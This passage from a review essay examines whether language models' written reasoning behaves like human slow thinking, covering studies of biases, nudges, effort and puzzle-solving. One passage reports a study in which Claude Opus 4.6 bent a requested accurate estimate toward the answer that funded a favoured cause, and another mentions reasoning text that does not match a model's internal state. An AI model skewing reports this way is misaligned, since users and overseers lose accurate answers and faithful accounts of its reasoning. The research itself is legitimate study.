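On the opposite reading, a checker can't do everything System 2 does. If each step of a proof offered ten choices, a 100-step proof would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, too many for a program to find a correct one by guessing blindly and having a checker reject the wrong ones. Something had to choose promising approaches and give up on bad ones. System 2 is also supposed to replace the answers it rejects. Lean can reject answers, but the replacements had to come from Claude or Alpöge.

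Alpöge did guide the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person may therefore have acted as the controller for part of the work. But a human controller can't explain Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier. The company reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

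The second reading is more convincing about who did the searching, although we can't tell from a finished proof how many of its own mistakes Claude would have caught without Lean. The planning results suggest that models can catch at least some, since the models in those tests got no feedback while they worked. Counting only the checker as System 2 would make guaranteed correctness part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich deliberately left accuracy out, and human slow thinking doesn't guarantee correctness either. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reported finding errors in the published arguments for the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, while producing a computer-checked version. Most of the errors were minor, but expert mathematicians had made them while thinking slowly.

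## Whether more reasoning removes intuitive errors

Slow thinking is supposed to catch the mistakes of fast thinking. If a model's written reasoning works like human deliberation, the biases that psychologists attribute to System 1 should shrink as the model writes more before answering. The 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues compared models' answers with and without reasoning, on questions with a right answer. Several 2026 experiments vary the amount of reasoning and use more everyday decisions.

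### Six biases and four thinking budgets

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested the prediction with 30 vignettes about decisions a manager has to make, five for each of six biases. Each vignette had a control version and one with a feature that sways people but should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. The model answered on a 7- or 11-point scale.

Kraishan tested seven models from four developers and compared each developer's reasoning model with one that answered without a thinking phase. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with thinking switched off. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The reasoning models had budgets of zero (where possible), 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Each model answered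 each version ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The bias score for a vignette is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_C is the average option chosen in the control version, μ_T is the average in the version with the biasing feature, and n is the number of options. The constant k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people show.

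Suppose a manager must decide what share of a budget to spend on training, from option 1 (nothing) to option 11 (all of it). In the control version, a model's answers average 5.0. In the other version, the model must first say whether the share should be more or less than 90 per cent, and its answers average 6.5. The score is (6.5 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.15. If the average had dropped to 3.5, the score would be −0.15. The absolute value of the score, |s|, is 0.15 in both cases and measures how far the irrelevant feature moved the answer, regardless of direction.

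The reasoning models were no less biased than their comparators. Their |s| was 0.031 higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157; 95 per cent confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The largest reduction within that interval, 0.010, is slight compared with the averages of 0.24 to 0.29 for the comparators from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen.

No model's bias reliably fell as it wrote more thinking tokens, either. Kraishan counted the tokens each model actually wrote, because the thinking budgets predicted that number poorly. The table shows the average count per call.

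| Budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

A budget only sets a maximum amount of thinking, and Claude stayed well below it. For GPT-5.1, the service that passed on the requests converted each budget into an effort level, and all three levels produced about the same amount of thinking. A researcher who recorded only the budgets would therefore have wrongly reported that GPT-5.1 stayed just as biased with eight times as much thinking. The budgets did not limit the other two models at all, and 79 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's calls exceeded the smallest budget.

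The experiment therefore tested fairly short reasoning. The longest average for any vignette and setting was about 3,400 tokens, while a reasoning model at high effort may write tens of thousands. Only Claude's reasoning lengths covered a useful range starting from zero. Still, Claude used only about 620 of the 8,192 tokens allowed, perhaps because the vignettes required little reasoning.

The biases themselves were also not the ones people show:

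| Bias | What it does to people | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pulls estimates towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | Same direction as in people |
| Framing | Changes their choice when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | −0.336 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | Makes losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
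| Confirmation | Favours evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Escalation of commitment | Keeps them investing in a failing project | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Availability | Makes events that come easily to mind seem likelier | −0.035 | No clear effect |

The uncertainty comes from having only five vignettes per bias. All seven models leaned the same way on loss aversion, for example, but the size of the effect varied so much between vignettes that a different five might have given another result.

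The reversals limit how much of the data can test the prediction, because deliberation can remove a human-like intuitive error only if the model makes that error without it. Anchoring was the only such error these models made reliably, with or without thinking, so the test rests on five anchoring vignettes. On those, the anchor affected answers as strongly at the highest amount of reasoning as at none.

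In the loss aversion result, |s| may also count sensible choices as bias. Kraishan suggests that the reversal is what a model would produce if it maximised expected value, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Loss aversion had the largest scores of the six, so it strongly affects the average.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for that suggestion. Models with thinking switched on were more consistent with the axioms of rational choice, such as the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, and it showed little loss aversion. But thinking did not make the model rational in general. It asked less for an object it owned than it would pay to buy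 the same object, the reverse of what people do. It also strongly preferred known odds to unknown odds when two gambles had the same expected value.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller tried to anchor the price, and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. Kraishan also tested a remedy that uses less compute, an instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. It lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and this could be due to chance (p = .057).

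### Preselected products and customer ratings

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without taking any option away. Some researchers divide nudges into Type 1, which work automatically, and Type 2, which give people something to think about. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested one of each on AI agents in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent used a web browser to choose one of two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw one product already selected (a default nudge), others saw one presented as having the highest customer satisfaction (a social nudge), and a control group saw neither.

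Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents on six models, half with reasoning switched off and half at high effort, and recorded 21,600 choices. They varied which product the nudge promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time.

With reasoning off, agents kept the preselected product 92 per cent of the time, and high effort lowered this to 86 per cent. When the nudge was a social one, a rating, high effort instead raised the share of agents choosing the promoted product from 96 to 98 per cent. High effort multiplied the odds of choosing the promoted product (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) by 0.51 for defaults and by 1.71 for ratings. The 1.71 makes a small change look large, because almost all the agents already followed the rating with reasoning off and few choices could change.

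Halimeh and colleagues call the pattern a "characteristic behavioural signature" of dual-process theory, since reflection weakened an automatic influence and strengthened a reflective one. They are careful to say that this concerns behaviour and that the agents need not have two cognitive systems. But even as a claim about behaviour, it fits the averages better than the individual models:

| Model | Kept the preselected product (reasoning off → high) | Chose the highly rated product (reasoning off → high) |
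|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | No clear change |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | No clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99.3% | 97% → almost 100% |

Reasoning clearly weakened the effect of the default in GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, and strengthened the effect of the social nudge just as clearly in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. No model clearly showed both changes, and in GPT-5.4 reasoning weakened the social nudge too. The dual-process signature, which combines the two changes, appears only when the researchers pool models that behave differently, but dual-process theory describes what happens within one mind.

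Some models could not have shown both effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already followed the rating every time, so reasoning could not increase the share of answers that did so. Turning reasoning on may also have had little effect on the Claude models only because they were already reasoning with it off. When Halimeh and colleagues asked the models to count letters with reasoning off, the Claude models spelled out the word in nearly all their visible answers, while the OpenAI models almost never did.

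A single process could also produce the pattern. A satisfaction rating is some evidence that a product is good, so an agent that knows little about the user's tastes has a reason to follow the rating. It has much less reason to keep a product just because the shop preselected it. An agent that weighed these reasons more carefully would rely less on the default and more on the rating, without switching between types of thinking. The experiment can't rule this out, because it included no social nudge that careful weighing would lead an agent to discount.

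The clearest support for the original prediction is Gemini 3.5 Flash, where high effort removed the influence of the default completely.

### What more effort achieved, and what it cost

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used a game in which some choices are better than others, unlike the shopping experiment, which had no right choice of tomatoes. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes with the values hidden, uncovers values one at a time, and then picks a basket. The score is the value of the basket minus the points deducted for uncovering values. The researchers compared 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with people who had played the same game.

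People chose a particular basket 51 per cent of the time when it was not the default, and 88 per cent when it was. Many models accepted the default even more often, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it every time. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 35 per cent of the time, and most of the weaker models took it significantly more often. Asking models to think step by step did not remove the difference.

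The strongest reasoning models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. But training a model to reason was not enough, since two other reasoning models, o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, accepted the default 100 per cent and 99 per cent of the time, respectively.

Cherep and colleagues then varied the effort setting. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 per cent of the time. At medium effort, it accepted the default less often than people did, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 took the random suggestion 64 per cent of the time at minimal effort and 60 per cent at low effort, and at medium effort it no longer differed significantly from people. All of GPT-5's answers came from the same parameters, so this is good evidence that more reasoning can reduce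 a bias in one model. But when the game made an unhelpful row of prizes cheaper to uncover, more effort made GPT-5 less likely to start there and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

With a default present, running GPT-5 at low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as at minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much. The extra effort improved the model's behaviour only to roughly that of people, who are themselves easy to nudge.

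Following a nudge is also sometimes the better choice. The default baskets in this game were good on average, and people's earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when they had a default. The random suggestions are a fairer test of whether reasoning removes an error, because a player has little reason to take a basket picked at random.

### Stereotypes in networks of words

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for differences in the knowledge that fast and slow thinking might draw on. They built three networks of words for people and three for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

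- Free associations link "doctor" to words that come to mind, such as "hospital". The researchers treat this network as System 1.
- Definitions link it to the words that define it, such as "medicine". They treat this one as System 2.
- Categories link it to broader and narrower terms, such as "neurologist". They treat this one as System 2 as well.

To measure gender stereotypes, the researchers activated a word such as "man" or "woman" in a network, let the activation spread along the links, and compared how much reached words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In the human networks, stereotypes were strongest in free associations and much weaker in definitions and categories. This held for words about character traits, professions, home and career, and art and science. The models showed no consistent pattern, and their association and category networks overlapped heavily. When asked for the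 opposite of a word that has none, such as "chair", the models tended to offer an associated word, such as "table".

This is weak evidence about deliberation, because neither the people nor the models thought for longer in one condition than in another. In the human data, thousands of volunteers supplied the free associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database compiled by specialists. A dictionary entry for "nurse" leaves out stereotypes because its purpose is to define the word. The drop in bias may therefore reflect the difference between volunteers and a reference work rather than two kinds of thinking in one person. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that their networks leave out the process of reasoning.

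### When deliberation fails in people

Someone who thinks written reasoning is like human deliberation can reply that people also often fail to reason their way out of a bias, as Beucler and De Neys concluded. Deliberation doesn't seem to give people much protection from nudges either. Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop from an experiment with human customers, in which how much people enjoyed effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference. They also cite research in which people were about equally easy to nudge whichever type of thinking they were using.

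This is a good reply to anyone who takes a null result as proof that models don't think as people do. Kraishan gave the vignettes only to models, so nobody knows whether more time would have made people less biased on them. A null result also doesn't conflict with Evans and Stanovich's definition, which leaves out accuracy. But if human deliberation often leaves biases in place, calling written reasoning System 2 is no reason to expect it to remove them, and that expectation is much of the label's appeal.

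The reversed framing effect is a more convincing difference from people. It also appeared in the models without thinking, so it is evidence about their direct answers more than about their reasoning.

Deliberation can also make people more biased. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a gun control supporter who explains away unwelcome figures. Models sometimes do something similar. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions to get 52.6, 48 and 41 million,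 and settled on 36 million.

Betley and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with less bias in most of the models they tested, but they point out that this could come from when the models stop. A model may stop early if its first estimate already favours the good cause, and keep revising if it doesn't. The long runs would then mostly be ones whose first estimate didn't favour the good cause, and those whose estimates never came to favour it would make long reasoning look unbiased. Claude models were also less biased at higher effort settings. This is better evidence that reasoning helped, because the researchers chose the setting before the model had made any estimate.

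### Problems in which a step can expose the error

Halimeh and colleagues found that high reasoning effort removed nearly all of the models' errors in counting letters, where answers are easy to check, but left their judgment highly susceptible to both nudges in the shopping experiment. The same six models did the counting task before the shopping experiment, at the same two reasoning settings. Some of the words were invented, so the models could not have memorised those answers. High effort raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 per cent. When asked how many times "w" occurs in "waspbewwy", GPT-5.4 was wrong in all 100 attempts with reasoning off and right in all 100 at high effort.

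More reasoning probably helps with counting because the count can contradict a first guess. If a model lists the letters one by one and counts three, an answer of two must be wrong. Similarly, a single addition shows that the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem is wrong. An anchored estimate can't be checked this way. If a model would have put 40 per cent of a budget into training and an anchor moves it to 55, no calculation shows that 55 is too high, and the model can easily argue for either figure.

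Training probably widens the gap, because developers have programs that can check mathematics and code but none that can tell whether an irrelevant number influenced a manager's budget.

Longer reasoning is fairly unlikely to lower accuracy on problems with checkable answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers had to build new tasks to find cases where accuracy fell.

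Belief bias is a useful intermediate case, because a syllogism is either valid or not, but the believability of its conclusion can still sway the answer. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured how much more accurate models were when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was 1.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, so these models showed almost no belief bias. But it was 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, and only 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.1. A thinking phase evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

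Other tasks with right answers confirm this. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy as much in models that reason by default as in models that can't reason. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models could work out what other people know, believe or want. Reasoning models clearly beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one set of questions, lost to them in every pairing on a second, and lost most comparisons on a third. In both studies, an early mistake need not lead to a contradiction later. For example, a model that has misread what someone believes can reason consistently from the misreading to a wrong answer.

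Sometimes a model favours an option only because of its place in the list, which gives it nothing to reason about. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that asking four small models to explain their choice before giving it strengthened this position bias in all of them and reversed its direction in Qwen3 8B. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, changed how often it reasoned but not its position bias.

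Longer reasoning can make models worse at recognising when a question has no answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models that answered directly recognised such questions 77.1 per cent of the time. The figure fell with each instruction to reason for longer, down to 62.1 per cent. The same instructions made almost no difference on ordinary questions.

Missing facts cause a similar problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005" and, after more reasoning, was "fairly sure it's 2005", but the date was wrong. In such cases the model sometimes invented details that supported its first guess. More reasoning can help a model work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't supply the date of an event if the model never learned that date and nothing in the prompt implies it.

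## Whether models spend effort where people do

Most adults know 2 + 2 at once, need a few seconds for 38 + 47, and may need several minutes for a logic puzzle. If a reasoning model deliberates in a similar way, it should write more before answering the problems that take people longest. Evans and Stanovich don't include speed in their definition of Type 2 thinking, so such a match can't establish that a model uses Type 2 thinking. But it would extend the claim about behaviour to cover models' effort as well as their answers.

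### Response times and token counts

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the effort that people and DeepSeek-R1 spent on the same problems, which were of seven types. Arithmetic was the least demanding type and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In ARC, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers measured the model's effort by counting the tokens in its chain of thought. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they did not use processing time because it depends mainly on the hardware.

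*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports two main correlations between how long people take and how long the model's reasoning chains are: a mean of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. The within-task correlation treats each problem as a data point and measures whether the problems that slow people down most also get the longest chains. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so chain length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a typical task.

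The second figure uses only seven data points, one per task, each pairing the average time with the average number of tokens. Averaging hides the differences between individual problems, where time and tokens match much less closely. With so few points, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.80 to just under 1. The correlation is strong for these tasks, but seven other tasks might have given a different result. It doesn't seem to depend on the ARC grids alone, since Hu and Wang left them out and still found a correlation of about 0.89 for two other models.

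### The objections of 2026 and the replies

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang describe the whole exchange.

Vankov and colleagues suspected that models had learned to be wordy. When they varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. They also found that models wrote long chains of thought for questions as simple as 2 + 2. If extra text doesn't improve the answer, its length may reflect habit rather than the demands of the problem.

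De Varda and colleagues replied that the chains are linked to accuracy and get longer with the features that make sums harder for people. Hu and Wang tested this on the two GPT-OSS models using four such features: subtraction instead of addition, carrying, a third number, and a second digit. The harder sums got longer chains in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence because it repeats 16 comparisons at three effort settings that barely differed. Sums with more numbers or digits also give a model more to copy out.

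Carrying is a better test, because 38 + 47 requires it but is the same length as 32 + 45. People took significantly longer on sums with carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more for sums with carrying in digits, at every effort setting, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not reproduce the pattern. The GPT-OSS-120B result is hard to explain as mere wordiness, but it is one effect in one model.

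Effort hardly changed accuracy, perhaps because a model can't improve much on problems it already solves. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran GPT-OSS-20B on everyday puzzles at low and high effort. Overall accuracy rose only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, but on the one-third of puzzles that people found hardest, it rose from 54 to 69 per cent.

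In the second letter, Yueqing Hu, who also led the study with Wang, argued that the text may be scaffolding, which steers the tokens that follow without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues answered that a chain's length can reflect how much effort a problem takes even if its content is unfaithful to the computation. Human response times work the same way. Wason and Evans's participants misreported why they had chosen their cards, but timing them would still have shown how long they took.

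This reply works only if harder problems consistently get longer chains, and they may not always. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to examine this link, and the subtitle of their paper, *Performative Thinking?*, calls it "brittle". Goodfire's *reasoning theater* reports that text that reads like deliberation but doesn't match the model's internal state is especially common on easier tasks. That could explain the long chains for 2 + 2.

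In the third letter, Dujmović compared the two systems to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, but this is no evidence that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues agreed that the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. They defended it at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns what a problem requires of any efficient solver, not the steps a particular solver takes.

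Given that concession, the correlations can support only the claim about behaviour, because a simple program that adds column by column also does more work when it has to carry a digit, and nobody would say it deliberates.

### Changing the effort setting and the training

Hu and Wang's main experiment, from May 2026, tested whether the match with people depends on how much a model writes. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. The average correlation with people's times was between 0.51 and 0.52 at all three settings. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

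The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion because the setting had little effect on the length of the chains. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost exactly as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, favouring "no change" by only about 2.4 to 1.

The setting has a much larger effect in some other models. In the game that Cherep and colleagues ran, GPT-5's costs rose steeply with each increase in effort. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), the average number of reasoning tokens never fell when the setting went up, and GPT-5.2 reached 7,611 per trial at its highest setting. Hu and Wang's test would be more informative on models like these. Their developers mostly hide the raw chains of thought, but Nous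 Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* points out that they usually charge by the token, so a researcher can still estimate how many tokens were used.

An earlier study gives better evidence that training matters. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of R1, which had itself learned by reinforcement. They compared these models with versions of the same models that had no such training and were told to think step by step.

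| Models | Mean correlation with people's times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six smaller models without imitation training | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six smaller models with imitation training | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Imitation made the models more accurate but less like people in where they spent their effort. Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that the imitators inflate their answers by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. That can't be the reason for the weaker match. The researchers correlated people's times with the logarithm of the token count C, and

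log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

Multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged, so if imitation had made every chain 2.44 times as long, the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. Imitation must instead have lengthened some chains much more than others, in a pattern that doesn't follow how hard people find the problems.

Part of the drop could also be noise. Hu and colleagues ran each problem once and had the model always choose the most probable token, which can cause repetitive loops. When Arthur instead sampled tokens from GPT-OSS-20B at random and averaged 25 runs, the model's correlation with people on the everyday puzzles rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

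Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, but its role seems smaller in their own results. DeepSeek-V3, which had no training to reason at length, already scored 0.56 for its match with human effort, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scored only 0.64.

### Puzzles with no formal clue to their difficulty

The form of a logic problem can reveal how hard it is. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is easy, and syllogisms with "some" and "not" tend to be harder. A model could learn from its training text that certain forms come with long solutions, and then write long solutions to those problems even when it doesn't need to.

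To avoid this, Arthur's September 2026 study used puzzles in abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for some facts. In one puzzle, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the puzzle's form doesn't indicate that or how long it should take to see it.

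Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such puzzles and ran seven reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3 on them. Longer puzzles took people longer (a correlation of 0.67). Because any solver has more to read in a longer puzzle, Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. For the reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The highest correlation corresponds to 30 per cent of the variation in people's times, or 35 per cent of what any predictor could explain given the noise in those times.

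People and models also tended to fail on the same puzzles. People got 82.5 per cent right on the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8 per cent on the ones it missed, which is slightly worse than guessing.

So logical form and length alone don't explain the match. The match also doesn't clearly require a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 had the weakest correlation, 0.20, but the gap between it and R1's 0.33 could be due to chance. Arthur suggests that a capable model can judge everyday stories like these from general knowledge, and that harder puzzles would separate reasoning models from other models.

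### Longer attempts that succeed and longer attempts that fail

People and models can find the same problems hard but respond differently to the difficulty. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (June 2026), Wang reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC grid puzzles, people who solved a puzzle had spent about 27 per cent longer on it than people who failed, but models' reasoning chains were about 26 per cent longer in failed attempts than in successful ones.

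People who solve a puzzle spend longer on it than people who fail, but this difference is clear only when comparing attempts at the same puzzle. Hard puzzles take longer and more people fail them, so without this control, human successes and failures seem to take about equally long.

Wang explains the difference with a rule for when further thought is worth its cost. A solver should continue as long as

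E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] − κ > 0

where V(s_t) is the expected value of answering after t units of thought, E is the average over what the next unit might bring, and κ is the cost of that unit. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and another minute would raise the chance of finding it from 0.50 to 0.53. The minute is then worth 0.3 points. Someone who puts the cost of a minute at 0.5 points should stop, while a solver with a cost of 0.1 should go on. Training that rewards only correct answers charges a model almost nothing for writing more, which could explain why models persist. Wang adds that training may also have rewarded long responses for their own sake.

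The data don't support as sharp a contrast as Wang's title draws between people who disengage and models that persist. Many people who failed had worked hard. In the slowest quarter of failed attempts, the median attempt included 79 changes to the grid, compared with 16 in the fastest quarter. These changes also account for about half of the extra time in successful attempts, and some of them are just drawing the answer. Each model tried each puzzle once and the data don't identify individual people, so the comparison is between different people, or different models, and can't show when any one of them gives up.

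The pattern also varied by task. On intuitive reasoning, the differences were in the same direction as on the grids, although the human difference could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, which requires working out how several things are ordered, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. Only a joint analysis found a difference between the groups, and each model had made only five to eight errors.

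Other studies find that models' wrong answers tend to follow longer attempts. In *How AI agents search*, from October 2026, AI agents that looked up information mostly spent less time searching and repeated fewer queries when their answers were correct, though the effects were small. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. But this comparison mixes easy and hard questions, so the extra time could reflect either persistence or difficulty.

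The content of people's reasoning also differs between failed and successful attempts. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that people devoted 25 per cent of their reasoning to monitoring and controlling their own thinking when they got the answer wrong, and 17 per cent when they got it right. Models' right and wrong attempts were harder to tell apart, but Wang found more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" in models' failed attempts at the ARC grids, even after allowing for length.

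### The Apple study and its critics

The best-known claim about models' effort comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

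Models without a thinking phase matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the largest. The chains of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was about to collapse, then got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

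Critics blamed the study's design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. When its author asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models did very well, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out. They could also have memorised the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

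Another objection was that the models didn't have enough tokens to finish. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000, so it would be sensible to stop early. But the chains started to shrink at around seven or eight disks, where the moves would take about 2,500 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and none of them hit the limit. The limit therefore explains the failures on very large puzzles but not why effort began to fall where it did.

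*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) accepts the drop in effort but interprets it as bounded rationality, or sensible behaviour by a solver with limited resources. It compares the models with people in a 1966 experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty. The participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, grew as people held more digits in memory, then shrank once the list was longer than they could remember. On this reading, people and models both reduce their effort when they are unlikely to succeed.

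The two curves have a similar shape, but the comparison assumes that the models had reached a real limit. Giving up on eight disks is not obviously rational when a few thousand more tokens of a simple routine would solve the puzzle. The paper also predicts that "rest" periods might restore a model's performance. People tire, but a pause doesn't change a model's parameters, so there is little reason to expect this. Wang's results also count against the comparison, since models wrote more in failed attempts at the ARC grids.

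The models in Apple's study are now old, but a later model also showed the drop in effort. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, itself no longer current, on 21 logic puzzles, with five examples at each level. The table shows how many examples GPT-5 solved in four of the puzzles and the average number of tokens it wrote.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
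| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Lightup | 5 (1,657) | 5 (7,587) | 5 (16,346) | 0 (29,066) |
| Mosaic | 5 (1,206) | 5 (3,708) | 4 (21,926) | 0 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

GPT-5 wrote more as Keen and Lightup puzzles got harder, even at the level where it solved none. On Mosaic and Galaxies, its effort dropped sharply at the hard level, where it also solved none. Neither bounded rationality nor a general tendency to persist explains both patterns.

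## Whether the written reasoning carries the reasoning

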